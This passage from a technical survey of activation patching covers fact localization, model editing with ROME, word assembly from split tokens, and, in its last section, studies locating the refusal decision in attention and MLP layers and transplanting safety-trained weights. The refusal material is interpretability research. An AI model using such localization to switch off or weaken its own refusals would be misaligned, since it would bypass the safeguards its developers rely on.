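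2. Search for a vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it overwrites the MLP delta at that token, while changing the model's general description of the subject as little as possible.
3. Change the output matrix so that it maps k* to v*:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which neuron activations tend to occur together. Multiplying Ŵ by k* cancels the fraction and leaves v*, and the factor C⁻¹ limits the change for other keys. Step 2 is a delta patch whose source value comes from a search instead of another run. ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer for 99.8 percent of 10,000 test facts. Fine-tuning a single layer achieved 99.6 percent, so success on the edited fact alone is weak evidence of where the original was stored.

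Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing effects barely predict which layers are best for editing a fact, though they should if tracing finds where the fact is stored. They tested 652 individual facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. ROME and similar methods work well in layers 4 to 9. For many facts, the largest tracing effects were in other layers, such as 1–3 or 16–20, but editing still worked. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

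ROME's scores leave little variation to explain, averaging 99 percent at layer 6 and more than 96 percent at every layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and adding the tracing effect explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. The relationship was strongest when the goal copied the tracing experiment by training the model to give the right answer from a noised subject, but even then the layer was a much better predictor.

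Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a run carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can override it. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to do so. Tracing did help choose the token, since ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens. But a successful edit in one MLP isn't evidence that this MLP stored the original fact.

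### Noise or another subject

The tracing results depend on how one removes the subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, swapping the subject instead of adding noise. They restored five neighbouring MLP deltas at a time at the last subject token. With noise, the effect peaked clearly near layer 16. With a swapped subject, the peak was hard to see, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Both methods also showed large effects in the first three layers, but GPT-2's first MLP strongly affects the output on any task, so these effects are weak evidence about factual recall.

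Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disturbs the model here too, as it did with the sentences about John and Mary. They don't claim that the noise results are an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks the swap gave the sharper peak. Another possible reason for the difference is that the answer is easier to change in a noised run than in a swapped one. A noised subject often leaves the model without a definite answer, so a few restored deltas may be enough to move it towards "Paris". If the base prompt is about the Colosseum, the unpatched layers keep writing facts about the Colosseum, and the restored deltas have to outweigh them.

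The choice of metric changes which token looks important. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the total by the sum for the middle subject tokens:

| Base prompt | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noised subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token clearly has the largest effect on probability. Its effect on logit difference is only slightly larger than that of other tokens when the subject is swapped, and smaller than that of the middle tokens when noise is used.

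### Optimal ablation

In 2024, Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed another way to remove information. They point out that replacing an activation can harm a model in two ways. It deletes information, which is what the researcher wants to measure, but it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant that does the least harm:

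a* = argminₐ E[ L(M(x; a), M(x)) ]

Here M(x) is the model's normal prediction for prompt x, M(x; a) is its prediction with the activation set to a, L measures the difference between them, and E is the average over prompts. By definition, the constant minimizes this average difference. It is the same for every prompt, so it cannot carry information about any particular one.

For causal tracing, Li and Janson replaced the embeddings of the subject tokens with a constant, trained separately for each site so that the run with that site restored came as close as possible to the original answer. They tested the method on GPT-2 XL with the facts from the original study and similar ones, holding back 40 percent of the prompts for evaluation. The mean probability of the right answer fell from 30.6 to 8.7 percent with the constant and to 12.3 percent with noise. Noise only partly removes the subject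 because it is added to the original embedding.

The effect of attention at the last token of the prompt became much easier to locate. Restoring the attention deltas of layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability, compared with 20.2 percent for the best window with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23, which probably contribute little, recovered 1.7 percent on average, against 7.0 percent with noise.

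The MLP results were less favourable to the original account. Li and Janson restored windows of five MLP deltas, either at all subject tokens or only at the last one. With noise, restoring only the last token recovered 19.3 percent, more than half of the 33.8 percent recovered by restoring all of them. With optimal ablation, it recovered 11.1 percent, less than a third of the 35.2 percent for all subject tokens. MLP deltas at the subject were therefore still important under optimal ablation, but the last subject token no longer had a special status. Zhang and Nanda's ratios for logit difference point in the same direction.

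### One layer or several

Most of the MLP results above come from restoring several layers together. To test whether the effect of such a window equals the sum of its layers' individual effects, Zhang and Nanda restored the MLP deltas in GPT-2 XL one layer at a time and added up the effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original study, the peaks for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the corresponding sums. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

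Some of this excess comes from measuring probability. Suppose the right answer starts at 10 percent and each of five MLP deltas raises its logit by 0.5. Restoring one of them raises the probability to 15.5 percent, so the five separate gains add up to about 27 points. Restoring all five raises the logit by 2.5 and the probability to 57.5 percent, a gain of 47.5 points. That is 1.7 times the sum, even though the layers in this example don't interact.

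But window effects typically exceed the sums by at least 20 percent across metrics and corruption methods, so probability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring neighbouring layers together also stops corrupted information from flowing between them, and that several layers may perform one step of the computation jointly. They recommend trying single layers first and reading a window's score as the joint effect of the whole window. The GPT-2 XL evidence therefore concerns a broad band of MLPs and doesn't support a claim about any one of them.

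### Which facts, and which models

A model can give a correct answer without recalling a fact. It might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" only because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the 1,209 correctly answered prompts behind the original conclusion. They judged that the model probably relied on such cues for 510 of them, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for it to have memorised.

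They then built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. One set contained well-known facts that the model answered consistently across paraphrases and without obvious cues. Another used invented people, about whom the model cannot have memorised anything. A third contained guesses, meaning answers that changed when the prompt was reworded. For comparison, they used sentences from Wikipedia whose next word isn't a fact.

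Tracing confirmed that the middle MLPs matter for the well-known facts. For invented people and guesses, the critical MLPs were late ones at the last token of the prompt. An average over all correct answers therefore mixes different mechanisms. But the middle MLPs also mattered for the ordinary Wikipedia sentences, so a peak in those layers isn't specific to factual recall and may partly reflect the general processing of names.

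Meng and colleagues found similar traces in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, except that attention in the first layers had a larger effect at the last subject token than in GPT-2 XL. A follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), repeated the freezing test on GPT-J and found that freezing attention at that token did not shift the results. Its explanation is that early attention recognises the subject's name and joins its tokens, while the MLPs recall the fact.

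*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 17 models, using 100 correctly answered facts. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar concentration in early MLPs. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, restoring early attention deltas at the last subject token had a larger effect than restoring MLP deltas. However, replacing these attention deltas with their corrupted values after a restoration barely reduced the recovery.

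Choe and colleagues concluded that this second test fails to suppress attention properly. They instead set the attention or MLP deltas of five neighbouring layers to zero at the last subject token. They then counted how many of the 50 most likely output tokens resembled words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. By this measure, attention contributed more than the MLPs in the Qwen-based models.

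These results don't establish that attention stores the facts in Qwen. GPT-J had already shown the same combination, in which restoring early attention had a large effect and freezing it had little. The explanation offered for GPT-J could also apply to Qwen. Without attention in the early layers, the position of "le" receives no information from "Space" and "Need", so the MLPs there cannot look up the right subject. Zeroing attention would then prevent recall even if the MLPs did all of it. Testing this would require giving the MLPs a correctly assembled name and then removing attention.

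### When the MLP is a mixture of experts

Some newer models replace each MLP with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller networks from which a router selects a few for each token. The block's delta is the combined output of the selected experts. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues tested whether a successful patch of such a delta can be traced to a single expert (*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, 2026). They noised the subject, restored deltas at the last token of the prompt, and measured the logit difference between the true object and a false one. They chose the layer and the expert using 128 facts and tested them on another 128.

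In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token, restoring the delta of layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90. Restoring the contribution of expert 69 alone raised it by 0.46. When that contribution came from a run on a different fact, the change was −0.03, so the expert's output was specific to the fact. But the patch never made the right answer the model's top prediction.

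Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Restoring the delta of layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but the most promising expert contributed 0.10, less than the other active experts did on average. The pair chosen by the router outperformed randomly sampled pairs by 0.30. In this case, the whole delta is an informative site to patch, even though the most promising expert alone is not.

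The patches were at the end of the prompt, so they don't test the claim about MLPs at the subject. Layer 44 is also close to the output of a 48-layer model, where an MLP may be strengthening an answer that earlier layers have already retrieved. Lu and colleagues say that their method doesn't identify where knowledge is stored.

In GPT-2 XL, the main evidence that MLP deltas at the subject contribute to factual recall is the freezing test and the persistence of their effect under optimal ablation. Both support the view that a band of MLPs turns a representation of the name into information that later attention layers use. The evidence doesn't single out one layer or one subject token, and it doesn't locate the weights that hold a fact. In other models, it is unclear how much of the early computation at the subject recalls facts and how much assembles the name from its tokens.

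## Word assembly: joining the pieces of a split word

A model receives a name like "Space Needle" in pieces, and the factual-recall experiments could not cleanly separate joining the pieces from looking up facts about the name. Researchers have also studied the joining step, called detokenization, by itself, mostly with ordinary English words. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, patched single attention and MLP deltas to find where it happens. Their main experiments use Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and they ran coarser versions on eleven other models.

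### Measuring whether a word has been rebuilt

Llama 2's tokenizer gives "table" a single token, but a researcher can feed the model "ta" and "ble" instead. The intact word then provides a reference for the split one. Busigin and Pinter compare the residual state at the last piece, h_split, with the state of the intact word, h_whole, in the second-to-last layer:

canonicity = (h_split · h_whole) / (‖h_split‖ ‖h_whole‖)

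This is the cosine similarity of the two states, so a value of 1 means they point in the same direction. The last layer would be a worse place to measure because it reshapes the state to predict the next token.

When canonicity is high, the model more often predicts the same next token after a split word as after the intact word. Its top predictions matched in 78 percent of cases among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, which averaged 0.97, and in 24 percent among the lowest fifth, which averaged 0.65. Canonicity can still be low when the model represents the word in some other usable form.

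### Two kinds of prompt pair

Some splits work and others fail, often for no obvious reason. Busigin and Pinter paired a successful split with a failed one that shared one piece with it and had a canonicity at least 0.30 lower.

- **Shared last token.** "po" + "or" rebuilds "poor" well (0.91), while "err" + "or" rebuilds "error" badly (0.48). There were 6,409 such pairs.
- **Shared first token.** "fo" + "lder" rebuilds "folder" well (0.94), while "fo" + "od" rebuilds "food" badly (0.51). There were 6,254 of these.

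The source run uses the successful split and the base run uses the failed one. All the patches described next are at the position of the last piece. The score is recovery, which is based on the similarity between a run's state and the source's intact word. It is the share of the gap between the base and source similarities that the patch closes. For example, patching the attention delta from "po" + "or" into the run on "err" + "or" tests how far the state moves towards "poor". Over all such pairs, the similarity averaged 0.44 before the patch, 0.69 after it and 0.91 in the source run, so the recovery is (0.69 − 0.44)/(0.91 − 0.44), or 53 percent.

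### The layer-1 patches

Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 1 is the second block. The table shows layer 1's results alongside the recoveries in the XOR network, where attention supplies a, which corresponds to the first piece, and the current token supplies b, which corresponds to the last.

| Patched delta | Shared last token: Llama 2 7B | Shared last token: XOR | Shared first token: Llama 2 7B | Shared first token: XOR |
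|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 53% | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| MLP | 28% or less | 100% | 53% | 100% |

When the last token was shared, patching before layer 1 had no effect, and the layer-1 attention delta recovered more than any other single delta. The best MLP delta, in layer 2, recovered 28 percent, and the layer-1 MLP delta recovered no more than that.

The patches also changed the model's predictions. With a shared last token, the attention patch raised agreement with the top prediction for the source's intact word from 3.5 to 27.6 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for successful splits. With a shared first token, the MLP patch raised it from 1.9 to 26.8 percent, compared with 64.0 percent for successful splits. Patches from an unrelated word raised agreement by one percentage point or less in both designs, although they recovered 8 and 12 percent of the canonicity gap.

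### Why attention looks decisive in one design and empty in the other

When "folder" and "food" are split into "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", the state at "fo" is the same in both runs at every layer, because information never flows back from later tokens. Attention at the last piece therefore reads the same vector from "fo". The attention weights could differ, since they also depend on the last piece, but in practice the two attention deltas are nearly identical, so swapping them barely changes the output.

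The MLP in the same block receives this common contribution plus the state of the last piece, which differs between "lder" and "od". The MLP's delta therefore differs too, and patching it has an effect.

"po" + "or" and "err" + "or" share their last piece but differ in the vector that attention fetches. Patching the attention delta gives the layer-1 MLP the signal from "po" together with "or", which is almost the input it had in the source run. The MLP then recomputes roughly the delta it wrote in that run. The 53 percent for attention therefore includes the response of this MLP and of every later layer.

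So the 1 percent means that attention delivers the same thing in both runs when the first token is shared, not that it is idle. Busigin and Pinter confirmed this by patching in the opposite direction, from the failed run into the successful one, which lowered canonicity only from 0.94 to 0.92. Without the other design, that result would suggest that the attention delta is unnecessary, but the patch had only replaced one copy of the signal from "fo" with another.

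### Where the XOR network and the model part ways

The XOR network correctly predicts the attention pattern and the strong MLP effect when the first token is shared. It also predicts that the MLP delta gives full recovery when the last token is shared, but this doesn't happen in Llama 2. Only the MLP writes to the output coordinate in the XOR network, whereas later layers in Llama 2 read the whole state at the last piece. After an MLP patch, that state still contains the information attention moved from "err".

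The 53 percent for the MLP also does not show whether the MLP delta carries the assembled word or a processed version of "lder" that later layers combine with "fo". Either would give a high score when only the last piece changes. A pair in which both pieces differ could distinguish the two, as the XOR pair (0, 1) and (1, 0) did. If the base is "ho" + "me" and the source is "fo" + "lder", an MLP delta that carries the assembled word should push the run towards "folder", and one that carries mainly the last piece should push it towards "holder".

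The designs with one shared token show that the MLP deltas depend on the first piece as well as the last. If the MLPs processed only the last piece, their deltas would be identical whenever that piece is shared, and the layer-2 patch could not have recovered 28 percent. But this result doesn't rule out that the deltas are a sum of one term for each piece, and no such sum can compute XOR.

Whether adding the vectors of a word's pieces is enough to represent the word seems to vary between models. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, ran two pieces of a word through a model separately, added the resulting vectors, and fitted a rotation from these sums to the vectors of whole words. They checked whether each rotated sum was nearest to the vector of the right word. For Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse this worked well at all depths. For Llama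 3 and 3.1 it worked moderately at the embeddings and failed almost immediately after that, unless the model had processed both pieces together. Llama 2 was not among their six models.

Gurnee and colleagues, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), found direct evidence that MLP neurons can respond to a combination of words. They searched layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B for neurons that detect two-word expressions such as "prime factors". For each of 21 expressions, they found many neurons that were active on the pair but almost never when either word appeared with a different word. The second neuron in the XOR network behaves like this, since it is active only when a and b are both 1. The study tested pairs of whole words, not fragments of one word.

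### What attention sends

Most of the attention effect in Llama 2 7B goes through three of the 32 heads in layer 1. Patching head 27 alone recovered 17 percent and patching heads 24 and 28 together recovered 7 percent, but patching all three recovered 39 percent, well above the 24 percent sum. Nearly all of the effect comes from the content the heads copy from the first piece. Patching their queries, keys or attention weights changed almost nothing.

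The heads' outputs only weakly resembled the embedding of the intact word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. This similarity predicted success moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.52. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention sends a small signal specific to the first piece, and that the MLP combines it with the last piece.

Evidence from newer models supports the attention half of this account. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split whole questions into single characters and gave them to Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. When they blocked attention between characters of the same word in early layers, fewer of the original words could be decoded from the residual stream, and the models answered fewer questions correctly. They did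 not test the MLPs separately in this experiment.

### What the MLP does with it

Setting the layer-1 MLP delta to zero at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any MLP. Removing the layer-0 MLP caused a similar drop. Removing an MLP after layer 3 had almost no effect.

An earlier study, *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024), had already given MLPs a central role in joining word pieces. It split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and, in Llama 2 7B, looked at the last piece for MLP deltas that decode to the full word. These came from about 5 percent of the layers. Without them, the share of words that could be decoded from the residual state fell from 85 to 18 percent. Removing random MLP deltas had very little effect.

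That test is partly circular, because it deletes the deltas that decode to the word and then tries to decode the word. A more convincing test split country names in two and had the model complete "The capital of [country] is", which it did correctly in 88 percent of cases. Removing random MLP deltas lowered this to 74 percent, and removing those that decoded to the country's name lowered it to 41 percent. Some apparent failures to recall a fact can therefore be failures to assemble the name.

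Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLPs as retrieving words from an internal lexicon, but Busigin and Pinter argue against a discrete lookup. They multiplied the layer-1 MLP delta by factors from 0 to 4 and found that canonicity rose smoothly up to a factor of 1 and then declined smoothly. However, the factor acts on the delta after the MLP has computed it, so scaling the output of a lookup table could give an equally smooth curve. A better test would scale the attention delta and check whether the MLP's response changes gradually or jumps.

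### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take more layers to assemble. Busigin and Pinter changed only the first piece and patched the whole residual state at the last piece. In Llama 2 7B, recovery reached 80 percent by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. The third piece adds much of the extra depth, and each piece after that adds less than one layer.

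The positions in between pass the signal along. Overwriting the state at one middle position with its value from the failed run lowered canonicity at the last piece, but only within a window of two or three layers. The window moved about one layer deeper with each successive position. Overwriting all the middle positions together lowered canonicity by up to 21 percent in five-piece words, 1.6 times the sum of the separate drops, so the routes partly compensate for each other.

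To compare models, they patched the whole residual state at the last piece of two-piece words that end in the same token. The table shows seven of the twelve.

| Model | Position encoding | Recovery at layer 1 | First layer with 80% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 82.8% | 1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Rotary | 62.2% | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 60.5% | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | 51.9% | 2 |
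| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 51.0% | 5 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 15.7% | 10 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 2.3% | 7 |

Rotary encoding and ALiBi make attention depend on the distance between tokens, while learned encodings add a vector for each absolute position to the embedding. All six rotary models reached 80 percent within three layers, and the five with learned positions needed five to ten. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia 410M was among those that got there within three layers. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but haven't tested, that a rotary head can pick out the preceding token in one step, whereas models with learned positions must first compute which token that is.

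One finding about GPT-2 fits the suggestion poorly. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) showed from the weights alone that GPT-2's first attention layer already favours nearby tokens and tokens that belong together. For "iens", the strongest match in two of the heads is "sap", as in "sapiens". Attending to the right neighbour is evidently not enough to assemble the word early.

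GPT-2 XL was slower, needing 14 layers to reach 80 percent for three-piece words and 17 for four-piece words. In the original tracing experiment on factual recall, the MLP effect at the subject peaked at about those layers, so some of that peak may come from joining the subject's tokens. The comparison is loose because the words here are ordinary ones split artificially.

### How far the result goes

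In the eleven other models, the evidence for two stages is less specific than in Llama 2 7B. Busigin and Pinter patched the residual state at the first piece to find the layer at which attention stops reading from it, and patched MLP deltas from failed runs into successful ones to see which did damage. In every model, the MLP damage peaked in or just after the layers where attention reads the first piece. The two stages cannot always share a layer. In Pythia, attention and MLP run in parallel, so the layer-1 MLP does not receive the output of layer-1 attention.

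Even in Llama 2 7B, the best patch in each design fails to recover 47 percent of the gap. With a shared last token, patching the entire state after layer 1 recovers only 60.5 percent, so most of that 47 percent is not in that state yet. This is probably because the first position still holds "err", and attention from layer 2 onward still reads from it. With a shared first token, the embedding of "od" stays in the stream after the MLP patch. Neither explanation requires another mechanism, but the experiments do not rule one out.

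The base run also always uses a split that the model handles badly, which may make it easier to change, as with the noised subjects in the factual-recall experiments. Every word in the study has its own token, which excludes most of the rare words and names that models receive in pieces in practice. Kaplan and colleagues could not decode 22.6 percent of naturally split words from any layer of Llama 2 7B, so the model may process some of these words differently.

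Word identity also has many possible values, and the Llama 2 experiments drew on 8,933 words. The score measures how far a whole state has moved towards one of them, so it identifies the layer and the type of delta but not a coordinate or direction that holds the word. Success or failure has only two values, and a single direction in the layer-2 state predicts it. Given one successful and one failed split, the probe ranked them correctly 94 percent of the time. Busigin and Pinter used this direction only for prediction, not for patching.

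## Refusal and instruction-following: which updates carry the decision

When patching an attention delta changes a model's answer, the change includes whatever later layers do in response. The 53 percent recovery from attention in the word-assembly experiments therefore included the effects of later MLPs, but the experiments didn't measure how large their share was. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured such a share for a different variable, a model's decision to refuse or answer a request.

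### Reading refusal from the residual stream

Weng and colleagues worked at the position from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. They scored how strongly a residual state h there favours refusing:

E(h) = log Σᵣ exp(zᵣ(h)) − log Σ꜀ exp(z꜀(h))

Here z(h) are the logits from applying the model's final normalisation and output matrix to h. The index r runs over eight tokens that often begin a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", and c runs over eight that often begin a helpful answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". With one token in each set, E would be an ordinary logit difference.

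Computing E before and after a layer's delta shows how much refusal evidence that layer adds. In the instruction-tuned versions of 18 Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, Weng and colleagues measured how much more each layer adds for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Summed over layers, this difference was larger for the MLPs than for attention in all 18. Probes, however, distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better from attention deltas than from MLP deltas, both in these models and in their 18 base versions.

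This suggests that attention supplies the information that a request is harmful and that MLPs turn it into a refusal. The MLP result depends somewhat on the choice of words. When Weng and colleagues tried four word lists on three models, the MLPs added more in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was one setting for Qwen3-8B, where attention added slightly more (7.73 against 7.16). More importantly, neither the probes nor the score is an intervention.

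### Restoring what the later MLPs wrote

To test the link, Weng and colleagues compared three runs on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt without interference.
2. In the patched run, they overwrite the attention deltas of several consecutive layers with those from a matched prompt of the other kind. A harmless prompt receives deltas from a harmful one, or the reverse. All later layers then recompute.
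3. In the restored run, they apply the same patch but also overwrite the deltas of several later MLPs with their values from the clean run.

Comparing the final refusal evidence S in these runs gives three quantities:

total effect: T = S_patched − S_clean

blocked effect: B = S_patched − S_restored

remaining effect: R = S_restored − S_clean

The total effect T is by definition the sum of the blocked effect B and the remaining effect R. Suppose the refusal evidence is −6 in the clean run, 2 in the patched run and −4 in the restored run. Then T = 8, B = 6 and R = 2, so restoring the MLP deltas removes 75 percent of the attention patch's effect.

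This test resembles the frozen-MLP test in factual recall, but the restored deltas come from an ordinary prompt instead of a noised one. The restored MLPs write what they would have written without the attention patch. If the patch still changes the output, it must act through another route, such as directly through the stream, through later attention layers or through the MLPs that were not restored.

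The prompts were 100 pairs from JailbreakBench, which matches each harmful request with a harmless one of similar sentence structure. For models answering without a reasoning step, restoring the chosen MLPs blocked 64 percent of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B when the deltas came from harmful prompts. In the other direction, the total effect for Llama was too small to distinguish from zero. Restoring the MLPs blocked 65 and 69 percent in the two directions for Qwen3-8B, and 82 and 87 percent for Gemma 4 12B.

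The models' written answers changed accordingly. Gemma 4 12B refused 14 of the 100 harmless requests in the clean run, 58 after the attention patch and 16 after the restoration. The counts were 11, 39 and 14 for Qwen3-8B, and 11, 24 and 14 for Llama.

Qwen3.5-9B was an exception. Restoring its MLPs blocked only 19 and 11 percent of the effect. The attention patch had changed its behaviour little, since the model refused 29 harmless requests both with and without the patch. Some of its layers use DeltaNet, a recurrent mechanism, in place of ordinary attention. The patch also did little when models reasoned before answering, perhaps because the finished reasoning was still in the context for later layers to read. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B refused seven harmless requests in the clean run and nine in the patched run.

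### MLPs against attention at the same layers

Restoring any set of later deltas might undo part of a patch, so Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment with attention deltas instead of MLP deltas. They used 50 prompt pairs to choose the layers and the other 50 to measure the effects. The table gives the blocked share of the total effect, pooled over both patch directions.

| Model | Patched attention layers | Restored layers | Blocked by restoring MLPs | Blocked by restoring attention |
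|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10–17 | 22–23 | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16–19 | 20–23 | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 24–28 | 32–35 | 82.8% | 19.2% |

A negative share means that the restoration made the patch's effect larger, which can happen when later attention layers counteract the patch. If a patch adds 10 to the refusal evidence and later attention removes 3, the total effect is 7. Restoring the clean attention deltas removes the counteraction, so the effect becomes 10 and the blocked share is −3/7, or about −43 percent.

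The comparison favours MLPs in all three models, and the difference between the two restorations was clearly above zero in both patch directions. However, Weng and colleagues chose the restored layers because the MLPs there add refusal evidence. They did not restore attention at the layers where it might matter most, so the table doesn't give the largest share that attention could block.

The choice of layers also affects the size of the result. The main experiment, which gave 64 percent for Llama, restored MLPs in layers 14 to 18, directly after the patched attention layers. The held-out comparison, which gave 26.5 percent, restored MLPs in two later layers and left the MLPs in between free to respond to the patch.

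Another control restored a random set of later MLPs of the same size:

| Model | Source of the attention deltas | Blocked by chosen MLPs | Blocked by random MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful prompt | 64.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful prompt | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmless prompt | 69.3% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Harmful prompt | 82.3% | 73.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Harmless prompt | 86.6% | 84.4% |

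The chosen layers did better than the random ones every time, but in Gemma the margin was small. Each model had only one random set, and Llama's random set shared three of its five layers with the chosen set. So there is good evidence that later MLPs carry much of the effect, but only weak evidence that particular layers do. Single attention patches fit this pattern, since they shifted the final refusal evidence but produced only a small response in the MLP of the same block. The response seems to be spread over many later MLPs.

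### What the blocked effect measures

The restoration experiment is a form of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Here the cause is the attention patch and the mediator is the set of later MLP deltas. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied the method to language models, with neurons, attention heads and whole layers as mediators.

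Patching an MLP delta on its own tests whether it is sufficient to change the answer. Restoring it while keeping the attention patch tests whether it is necessary for that patch to work. The two tests can give opposite results. In a toy model whose output becomes 1 only if both the attention patch and the MLP response are present, the MLP response is necessary but not sufficient. In a toy model where either is enough, it is sufficient but not necessary.

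| Attention deltas | Later MLP deltas | Output if both are needed | Output if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0 | 0 |
| Patched | Free to respond | 1 | 1 |
| Patched | Restored to clean values | 0 | 1 |
| Clean | Copied from the patched run | 0 | 1 |

If the effect requires both the attention and MLP deltas, restoring the MLP deltas to their clean values blocks it completely, but copying the changed MLP deltas into the clean run produces none of it. If either set of deltas is enough on its own, restoring the MLP deltas blocks none of the effect, but copying the changed ones into the clean run transfers all of it.

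Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between the two measurements the interaction. In the notation of this example, it is:

interaction = S_patched − S_copied − S_restored + S_clean

The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the model that needs both and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the model that needs only one. The blocked effect equals the effect of copying the MLP deltas alone plus the interaction.

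*Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) used the restoring version, in which the direct and indirect parts always add up to the total. It notes that the 2020 work on gender bias used the copying version, in which they are guaranteed to do so only in linear models.

To measure how often the difference matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ranked all attention heads in a model by both methods and correlated the rankings. The correlation was 0.996 for prompts that differ in a single word, such as a singular or plural noun, but 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on sentences like the one about John and Mary, where the prompts differ more. The interaction tends to grow with the distance between the two runs. The JailbreakBench pairs have similar sentence structures but ask for different things, so some interaction is likely.

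Weng and colleagues did not run the condition in the last row of the table, so their results don't separate the interaction from the effect of the MLP deltas alone. In their single-layer patches, however, swapping one MLP delta between a harmful and a harmless prompt generally moved the refusal evidence in the expected direction, especially in later layers. The MLP deltas therefore have some effect without the attention patch, which rules out the extreme case in which both patches are always needed.

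### Moving weights instead of activations

Weng and colleagues found that, in all 18 models, the MLPs added more in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version. They also found that harmful and harmless prompts were already easy to tell apart in the base versions. These results don't show which weights are responsible.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They then counted refusals on harmful prompts that the trained model refuses and the other answers, using 30 prompts from each of three benchmarks. In a Qwen-based pair, copying all MLP weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals, and copying all attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. In a Llama-based pair, the counts were 21, 4 and 17 for MLP weights and 5, 0 and 0 for attention weights.

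These results agree with the restoration experiment on the type of layer but less clearly on depth. Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added blocks one at a time, always choosing the block that produced the most refusals. In all six searches, the first block chosen was layers 8 to 11. Weng and colleagues found most of the added refusal evidence in the last quarter of the network.

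The two findings are compatible if earlier MLPs change the representation of the request and later ones convert it into the first word of an answer. The score E measures only evidence already in a form the output matrix can decode, which favours late layers. The concentration in late layers also depends on the prompt format. When Weng and colleagues gave the base and tuned models exactly the same text, the last quarter of layers had a higher share after tuning in only two of six pairs.

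In the Qwen-based pair, the copied MLP weights also made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts, so the copied weights don't isolate a decision about harm. The attention weights caused none of these refusals. The blocks' effects aren't additive either, since in five of the six searches adding another block at some point reduced the number of refusals.

### Not using a forbidden word

For a simpler instruction, the evidence on individual layers is less clear. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, prompts such as "The capital of France is" with an added instruction not to use the word "Paris". The model avoided the forbidden word in half of the 250 prompts used for patching and failed to in the other half. For each prompt, Rana patched activations from a run without the prohibition into the run with it, at the position from which the model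 predicts its answer.

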